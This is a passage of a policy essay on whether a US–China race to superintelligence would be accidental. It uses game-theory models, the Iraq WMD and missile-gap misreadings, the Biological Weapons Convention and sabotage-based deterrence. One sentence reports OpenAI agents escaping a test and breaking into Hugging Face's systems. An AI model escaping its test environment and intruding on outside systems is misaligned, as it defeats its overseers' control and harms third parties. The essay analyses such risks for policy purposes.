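| 0.1 | 1% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001% | 2% |

In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and costs from 0.9 to 10, talk would leave about a 51 per cent chance that at least one side builds. That is far better than a certain race, but the chance gets close to zero only when a side would gain almost nothing from building alone.

Talk can also fail completely, because there is always a stable outcome in which both sides ignore the messages. If committed builders are common, nothing a state says can persuade its rival to trust it, and in a prisoner's dilemma every state is a committed builder. Talk also can't help if the problem is a faulty warning system rather than uncertainty about motives, which matters for a red line whose monitors produce false alarms.

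Third parties can also disrupt communication between leaders. In the 2011 paper, an extremist in one country can make conflict more likely by sending a provocative message, even though everyone knows he wants a conflict. Each leader expects the other to react, so neither can safely be the only one to ignore him. The paper's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada.

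### Repeated encounters

Rival states also deal with each other repeatedly, and they can misread what happened last time. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that meet generation after generation, where each generation knows only an impression of the last encounter, which may be wrong. In the model, a misperception can start a conflict between two groups that both want peace, and the conflict lasts until another misperception ends it.

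In the basic version of this model, messages carry no information if the sender gives nothing up to send them. A reassurance that requires a sacrifice can make conflicts start less often, provided the sacrifice is the right size. If it is too small, aggressive groups imitate the reassurance, and if it is too large, nobody sends one. Such reassurances do not shorten a conflict that has already begun.

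If an attempt at reassurance becomes public, its success can lead to lasting peace between the groups, and its failure to lasting distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless one success is likely to make the public more trusting. The groups they study have far shorter memories than the American and Chinese governments, so they may exaggerate how permanent these outcomes would be, but the failure of a red line would be very public.

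### Models of an AI race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would defeat its own purpose. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, as advocates of an American race assume, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overturn the state's democracy. The paper concludes that each state should prefer mutual restraint, which makes the game a stag hunt.

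They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for building alone and 0 for falling behind alone. With these payoffs, a state would do better to hold back unless it thought the chance that the other side was building exceeded 89 per cent, which fits their claim that verification could be "far from perfect". But these numbers make falling behind only slightly worse than racing. If falling behind were worth −80 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to 9 per cent.

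In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They expect that a government that puts its own survival first would build it. The disagreement with premise 4 is therefore mostly about how bad it would be to come second, which their argument does not settle.

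*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the danger of superintelligence determines which game the states are playing. A state that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology.

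| Cost of catastrophe | Best choice for each state | Tolerable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race whatever the other does | None |
| 2 | Pause if the other is likely enough to pause | 21% |
| 3 | The same | 52% |
| 5 | The same | 80% |
| Above 8.9 | Pause whatever the other does | Any |

An accidental race is possible only between 1.6 and 8.9, and a doubt below 10 per cent can cause one only between about 1.6 and 1.8. That would make premise 4 true in a narrow range of cases. However, the model scores a safe defeat at zero, far better than a catastrophe, and anyone who accepts premise 4 would dispute that scoring. The 15 per cent figure is a rough estimate from surveys of researchers, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. The states in the model also choose only once. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake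 it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. The formula has no term for a disaster that harms both sides, and the incentive to race follows almost directly from that omission. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a prospective one. Governments may well think this way, even if it is a poor guide to their interests.

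A leading state could also try to make second place less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage and tries to show its rival that it would not use that advantage against the rival's sovereignty. The rival cannot see whether the state is sincere. If the signal convinced the rival and cut *d* from 101 to 11, the tolerable doubt in the earlier example would rise from 1 to 10 per cent.

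The amount of doubt each side can tolerate may also change while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies two powers that stop developing more capable models while their computing power continues to grow. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret violator can advance. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

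The two sides can sustain the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. In the illustrative scenario, that holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Even while the pause is sustainable, a race between them is also a stable outcome. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might reveal.

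### Which game Washington and Beijing think they are playing

How a government acts depends on which game it believes it is in, and there is little evidence of what either government believes. Some American statements fit a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark that whoever wins "SI" wins suggests he sees a large gain from leading alone. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. They add that the dominant view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead, which would not require racing to superintelligence.

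*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that only Washington has so far appeared to promote the idea of an AI race. Opponents of a pause point to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment to back it. A company's plan is weak evidence of what its government wants, though Beijing would presumably have to restrain companies like Alibaba if it agreed to a red line.

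Xi's public requests that humans keep control of AI better fit a stag hunt, in which each side would refrain from building if it expected the other to refrain. But in Baliga and Sjöström's account, the most aggressive states sound as dovish as the peaceful ones, so these requests don't show which kind of state China is. Hawkish American talk is also ambiguous, since it could come from a state that would refrain if it expected China to do the same. Their result also depends on both sides understanding what each message means, and Washington and Beijing have no such shared understanding.

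Roussel and colleagues think that governments are growing more worried about losing control of AI, which would move both states towards the stag hunt. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the network of safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and voters, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. We can infer little from it about how Trump or Xi would rank racing against coming second.

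The two governments might also rank the possible outcomes differently. If the United States wanted to build regardless of what China did, China would have good reason to build as well, and the resulting race would not be accidental. Talks in which each government explained its ranking could reduce doubt about motives, but only if neither saw much to gain from building alone.

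## How ambiguous signs are read as cheating

How much the United States and China distrust each other depends partly on how their analysts read ambiguous evidence. Premise 5 is that each state reads signs of the other's hedging or ordinary secrecy as violations. American analysts made that mistake about Iraq before the 2003 war. They made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s but corrected it within a few years.

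### When missing evidence counts as evidence

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden laboratory. An inspection with a one-in-four chance of detecting such a laboratory then finds nothing. By the method used earlier for test bans, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 33 per cent. If the rival could hide the laboratory from any inspection, the estimate should stay at 40 per cent rather than rise.

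An analyst who expects concealment can easily mistake a lack of evidence for a sign of cheating. Finding no trace of a secret laboratory is consistent with a well-hidden one, but it is at least as consistent with there being none. One way to catch this error is to ask what finding would lower the analyst's suspicion. If admissions, denials and silence would all raise it, the analyst is no longer learning from the evidence.

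Past deception is a sound reason for suspicion, because a state that hid one programme is more likely to be hiding another, and because it shows analysts that their methods miss things. But analysts should count that history once, in their starting estimate, and not again each time a search finds nothing. A refusal to admit inspectors is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheaters refuse more often than compliant states do. Analysts who don't know a rival's other reasons for refusing will overestimate the strength of that evidence.

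### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq gave American analysts good reasons for suspicion. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein put more resources into a nuclear programme and hid it better. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, describes how Iraq pursued several ways of enriching uranium while avoiding sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. In November 1990 US analysts had detected no coordinated weapons programme and, relying too heavily on that lack of evidence, thought Iraq unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from an official inquiry into the later intelligence failure, says they learned after the Gulf War that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected.

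The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and tied the lifting of sanctions to its cooperation with inspectors. Saddam first told his scientists to resume enrichment work but soon changed his mind and had the banned weapons secretly destroyed. Iraq also destroyed many of the records that could have proved this. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil had advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to be short, but the inspections dragged on and Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed.

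Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told inspectors about the old programmes. Iraq then released boxes of hidden documents, which officials had moved to a henhouse on Kamil's farm so that he would take the blame. The CIA concluded after the 2003 invasion that the release had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, the documents deepened suspicion because they described germ warheads and bombs that the UN had not known about. That reaction was partly reasonable, since the documents proved Iraq had lied for four years. But they were much better evidence of what Iraq had in 1990 than in 1995.

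### Why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors

Iraqi leaders had come to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American officials gave them reason to believe this. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it US policy to seek Saddam's removal.

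Inspections also threatened Saddam personally. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites with this problem, such as the office itself and the presidential palaces.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leadership had trouble controlling its own officials, some of whom feared that new disclosures would anger Saddam even when he had authorised them. These explanations are compatible, and Iraq has no weapons left to hide in any of them. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence in the captured records for another popular theory, that Saddam wanted Iran and Israel to think he was still armed.

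### How US intelligence reached the wrong answer

US intelligence had little evidence about Iraq's nuclear program after the inspectors left in 1998. Analysts had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they did not know whether it had started. In 1999 they had no specific evidence that it had, but noted that the inspectors' absence gave it more opportunity. At the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps toward a bomb.

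In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Army specialists in conventional weapons supported the CIA, judging the tubes poor material for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. The tubes matched the size and material of rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have counted as evidence either way.

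In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The case for germ weapons was no stronger, because almost everything the agencies knew about Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings made the evidence seem stronger than it was, because a series of reports from one source looked like independent confirmation.

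Even Iraq's attempts to comply looked like deceit. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the United Nations an intercepted Iraqi order to remove mentions of "nerve agents" as proof of concealment. A Pentagon study later found that he and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

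After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission considered the analysts' initial suspicion reasonable but blamed them for letting it harden "into a presumption" and then demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had changed their judgments. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for failing to see events "through an Iraqi prism". The analysts were partly right, since Iraq did plan to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

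Iraq is strong evidence that analysts can mistake a disarmed state's secrecy for cheating, but weaker evidence about the consequences of that mistake. Scholars still dispute whether fear of Iraqi weapons or a desire for American dominance drove the invasion (*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*, 2023), so a correct estimate of Iraq's weapons might not have prevented the war. Iraq was also far too weak to respond to American suspicion with an arms race.

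### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs. It had tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that autumn. No agreement limited missiles, so the question was how fast the Soviet Union was building them, not whether it was cheating. The early forecasts in the table below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the later ones come from declassified US intelligence estimates.

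| Forecast | Predicted Soviet force | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 missiles by 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 missiles by 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 missiles by the end of 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 250 launchers by mid-1963 | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |

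The early forecasts described what the Soviet Union could build, but politicians compared them with what the United States planned to build. The Pentagon did not start telling Congress what it thought the Soviet Union probably would build until January 1960. The same confusion could easily arise over AI. The earlier calculation that China's known chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under a month does not show whether China will do so.

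The Air Force also had reason to prefer high estimates of Soviet missile numbers because it wanted more missiles of its own, as did Democrats, who wanted to attack a Republican president. Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the actual number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

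The United States built more missiles partly because of these fears. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961, told President Kennedy in a recorded White House conversation that the missile-gap myth had done "great harm" to the country (the recording is in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*). In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States build a smaller arsenal. By then the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most of them deployed after analysts had corrected the estimate, which shows that correcting a mistaken reading does not necessarily reverse the buildup it prompted.

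### What made the correction possible

The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced uncertainty about the Soviet missile force. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to another satellite mission in late 1961, and a CIA history (1975) also credits human agents and intercepted communications. In September 1961, the intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers.

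Analysts knew what to look for because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range. They also had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. If ten more launch complexes had been scattered at random across those areas, analysts with coverage of only half the area would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing all ten. The many suspected sites that turned out to be empty were therefore now real evidence of a small force.

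The agencies had also given figures that later evidence could prove wrong. The Air Force still believed there were about 50 launchers, but its dissent appeared alongside the majority's figure, so both could be checked. In Iraq, the main dispute was over the purpose of a few tubes, and photographs could not settle it.

Finding a large AI data centre is like finding a missile site, but working out what its chips are computing is more like judging the tubes. Satellites may therefore correct an exaggerated count of Chinese data centres but do little to correct a mistaken belief about what goes on inside them.

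### What Washington and Beijing already suspect

No limit on AI training is in force yet, so neither government can accuse the other of breaking one, but they already suspect each other of other kinds of wrongdoing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the reaction to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American ones. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Washington could see the release as theft, while Beijing saw the accusation as an excuse to hold China back.

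An unexpectedly strong model can also suggest hidden chips. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s that it could not discuss because of US export controls. His suspicion was plausible, since smugglers do get controlled chips into China. But good algorithms can also produce a strong model, and the model's quality alone does not show whether they or smuggled chips mattered more.

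Chinese officials are suspicious of American technology in turn. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. Members of the US Congress had proposed making chips report their location to prevent smuggling, a feature that verifiers of an AI agreement might also want. Xiao adds that a Chinese government database later listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The US has meanwhile restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds.

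Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, while American laboratories mostly keep their best ones closed. A Chinese analyst might conclude that Anthropic withheld Mythos for safety or that it was saving the model for the US government, and has no good way to check which is true. Xiao works at a Chinese university and was writing to encourage talks, so the article is only indirect evidence of what officials in Beijing believe.

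Xiao also warns that one government could mistake an accident for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company's systems instead, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether someone had sent them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang largely accept the argument against unverifiable promises, and call a treaty without verification "toothless". They think the threat of sabotage can deter states where a promise cannot. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it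 already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Their ladder of escalation has five steps.

1. Spies read a laboratory's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

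To act on this threat, a state must first recognise a dangerous project, which brings back premise 2. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, since a new algorithm may matter more and work may be spread over many laboratories. A breakthrough may also come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. The United States might miss a real project, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dangerous project, and sabotage it.

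MAIM could also make misreading more likely. A state that fears sabotage gains by looking weaker than it is, whereas Khrushchev gained by looking stronger. A rival of such a state would have reason to distrust any sign of slow progress, much as American analysts distrusted Iraqi denials. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A laboratory might also blame a foreign attack for an ordinary failure.

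### From a mistaken reading to an attack

An attack can look worthwhile on thin evidence if coming second would be bad enough. Suppose the United States would lose 101 if China completed a forbidden model, as in one of the earlier examples, and an attack would certainly stop it. If a covert cyberattack meant a loss of 1 for the United States, counting the risk of retaliation, it would be worth making once the chance of a forbidden run exceeded about 1 per cent. A missile strike that meant a loss of 50 would require a chance of about 50 per cent. Mistakes are therefore most likely on the lower steps of the ladder. If the United States attacked while China was complying, China would have evidence of American hostility and a reason to retaliate or to move its work somewhere better hidden, as Iraq did after 1981.

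A slow exchange of sabotage seems more likely than the faster spiral AI Frontiers warns of, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Destroying a Chinese data centre would not stop Chinese hackers from attacking American ones, so striking first would give less protection than it would if the strike could destroy the enemy's weapons.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They expect spying to reveal more than chip counts do, because a single flaw in an office messaging program or a phone can expose what a company's researchers are discussing. AI Frontiers agrees that American labs are badly protected but expects Chinese ones to be much harder to penetrate. To limit the damage from mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and build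 data centres far from cities. They also hope that AI systems will one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies, though they call this speculative.

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage mainly answer that the threat would give states leverage to demand inspections, so states would not have to rely on spies alone. Threats did get inspectors into Iraq. But Iraqi leaders cooperated less once they believed the punishment would continue whatever they did, and their fullest disclosure made the inspectors more suspicious. China would have to believe that opening its data centres would end the threat of sabotage, even though doing so would also show the United States where to strike.

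## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without verification

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors, and neither country could check whether the other was complying. The Soviet leadership had already approved a secret programme that would break it. The convention is the closest parallel to the argument about AI, but it did not lead to a two-sided arms race, because the United States had already given up its own germ weapons and never went back to them.

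Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas, two American researchers who interviewed former Soviet scientists and published a long history together in 2012. Leitenberg (2014) summarised the findings for the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) tried to explain why Soviet leaders began the programme.

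### What the convention forbids

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, separating them for the first time from chemical weapons. On 25 November President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the Americans.

Members of the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The convention prohibits germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It does not list forbidden germs, so a flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

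The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, and the two superpowers removed both provisions. Leitenberg's testimony does not explain why, but there are some likely reasons. A state has to study dangerous germs to make vaccines against them, and a ban on research would have threatened that work. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. Washington had less reason than usual to insist on them because it had just closed its own programme on the ground, quoted by Zilinskas, that such weapons "lacked military usefulness".

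### Vaccines, fermenters and weapons

Even with inspectors, the convention would have been hard to verify, because Soviet institutes did offensive and defensive work side by side. The army's Kirov Institute, which led all Soviet research on germ weapons, also developed an anthrax vaccine for farm animals. By 1960, vets were giving it to 140 million animals a year, and annual anthrax deaths among domestic animals had fallen to 3,500, from 30,500 in 1947. To test a vaccine, scientists grow the germ and expose animals to it, much as they would to test a weapon. One official aim of the defensive programme was to assess the damage an enemy's germ "recipes" could do, which takes some knowledge of how to make them.

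Factories reveal little more, because fermenters, the tanks in which manufacturers grow microbes, can produce medicines as well as weapons. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry making drugs, dietary supplements and protein from microbes, so another plant full of fermenters did not look out of place. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of weapon agents within a year of an order. An inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons, only more capacity than its civilian products seemed to need. This is why Vaynman and Volpe place biological weapons in the "dead zone" of their scheme, along with cyber weapons and drones.

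### A new programme under civilian cover

Soviet work on germ weapons began in 1928 but was going badly by the late 1960s. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress modern genetics. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons pointless, and one scientist from the programme later said the military had considered closing it.

In Zilinskas's account, two men revived the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well connected in the Communist Party, saw Western biologists learning to alter genes and feared that Soviet science would fall hopelessly behind. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed the new methods to develop weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, supported the idea within the army. Several scientists said that Ovchinnikov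 had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and research money. He is supposed to have remarked that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

Leitenberg dates the leadership's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. A secret decree created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to the General Staff. Leitenberg's slides, published by the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, describe layers of cover stories. The "open legend" presented an institute as a civilian laboratory, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian. The "closed legend" admitted to military work but called it defensive. Few people were cleared to know officially that the purpose was offensive, including only 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector,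 a virus institute.

The programme grew to 40 or 50 research and production sites and employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, described stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. He wrote in *Biohazard* that they were for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg doubts that most of the United States was within reach, because the bombers that would have carried these weapons could get no farther than Alaska and he found no evidence of a missile warhead for them. He adds that the stockpiles still consisted of older strains in 1990. Scientists had tested genetically engineered strains, but none had gone into storage after almost twenty years of work.

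### An outbreak, two defectors and an admission

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over nearby districts and six villages. At least 68 people died. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and complained that the Americans were harming the convention and détente.

Outsiders could not easily disprove the story about meat, since natural anthrax still occurred in the Soviet Union. As with the tremor near Lop Nur, only a prompt inspection could have explained the outbreak. The convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. American spying could not make up for the lack of inspections. The 2012 history calls US intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", according to a review of the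 book, FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then privately asked Moscow to close the programme, raising the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, said he knew none of it was true.

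The Politburo papers also show that by November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, Soviet leaders were discussing the destruction of the stockpiles. The CISSM slides attribute this to negotiations over a separate ban on chemical weapons, which Soviet officials expected to bring foreign inspectors to their sites. The military won repeated delays, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The research continued. Still, the prospect of inspections under a treaty still under negotiation seems to have done more to eliminate the stockpiles than the convention had done in eleven years.

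President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and ordered an end to it in April. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but kept them in their jobs.

### Visits, protocol talks and 2026

After another defection, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992 that promised access to its military biological sites. American and British teams made some visits over the next two years, but the main military laboratories stayed closed. Russian negotiators used their reciprocal rights under the statement to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also demanded agreement on definitions and procedures before anyone visited a Russian military site. The talks ended in 1996. Western governments had more success by paying to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work, which got them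 inside the institutes and let them see what the scientists were doing.

Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again says that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he did not know whether offensive work continued there.

Members of the convention also tried to add verification that would apply to every member. Experts studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994, and diplomats negotiated a protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the protocol would not reliably detect cheating and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The transparency–security trade-off therefore made verification hard to accept for a state that had already disarmed as well as for one that had cheated.

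The current attempt is a working group that members set up in 2022 and that can decide only by consensus. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August 2026, though they may still withdraw their agreement to any of it if the whole report fails. The draft would create another group to discuss verification but would not provide for inspectors, and delegates disagree over whether any measures the new group produced could be legally binding. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing.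 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions whether delegates made enough progress in August to finish on time.

### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

Premise 5 implies that Soviet officials would have mistaken American compliance for cheating, and some of those in the programme probably did. Former scientists recalled briefings in which KGB officers claimed that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The officers never produced evidence, and some listeners saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism.

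The United States tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons program. It let reporters watch the destruction of its stocks, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation around former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. An American reporter noted that the conversion had hardly begun and wondered whether the visitors still suspected secret weapons work. The visitors could not have learned from an empty building whether the work had ended or moved, and the Soviets theorized that it had moved to universities and private companies.

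American publications may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers took it as a sign of official approval, because an article like that usually would have been one in the Soviet Union. He also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals found signs of "genetic weapons" in Pentagon budget documents, but it came out years after the decision, too late to have influenced it.

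The top leaders' beliefs are much less clear. Zilinskas reasons that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. Leitenberg points out that their agencies never found a site where it could have continued. Even so, in May 1990 a party secretary, Lev Zaikov, told Gorbachev in a memorandum on the Soviet programme that the Americans had one too, and Gorbachev repeated this to Western leaders. Gorbachev was denying the Soviet programme at the time, so his remark is weak evidence of what he believed.

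Leitenberg and Zilinskas can document the programme far better than the reasons for it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A large offensive programme continued after 1972 | Former staff, Politburo papers from 1986 to 1992, Yeltsin's admission |
| Ovchinnikov won over the party leaders | Near-agreement among the scientists interviewed; an account of his memorandum from Pasechnik, who never read it |
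| KGB officers said the United States was cheating | Former scientists' memories |
| Smirnov used that claim to persuade doubtful generals | Inference from his position and from how the army chose other weapons |
| The weapons were meant for survivors of a nuclear war, or for China | Guesses by scientists who lacked the clearance to know |

Zilinskas relies heavily on a two-volume study of Soviet planning to describe how the army made decisions, but the word "biological" never appears in that study. He marks most of his inferences with "probably" or "would have", and Russia does not allow access to the records that could confirm them.

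### The American deception operation

From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They did this partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. At first, the messages on germ weapons were meant to mislead Soviet scientists about which germs the United States preferred. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the messages also claimed that the United States had secretly kept an offensive programme, while Washington was trying to show that it had stopped.

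According to Leitenberg, no other agency supervised the operation or knew of it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, after the FBI described it to a group that included State Department officials and one listener raised the alarm. The operation ended by mid-1971. It is unclear from Leitenberg's slides whether the Americans sent a last message to correct the story.

The false messages could have influenced the Soviet programme, since they coincided with Ovchinnikov's lobbying and stopped only months before the leadership approved the new programme. The 2012 history said that Soviet officials had increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so, and that this "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax work, as Bangor Daily News quotes it. FAS summarises the book more cautiously, saying that the messages may have reinforced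 a belief the Soviets already held. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

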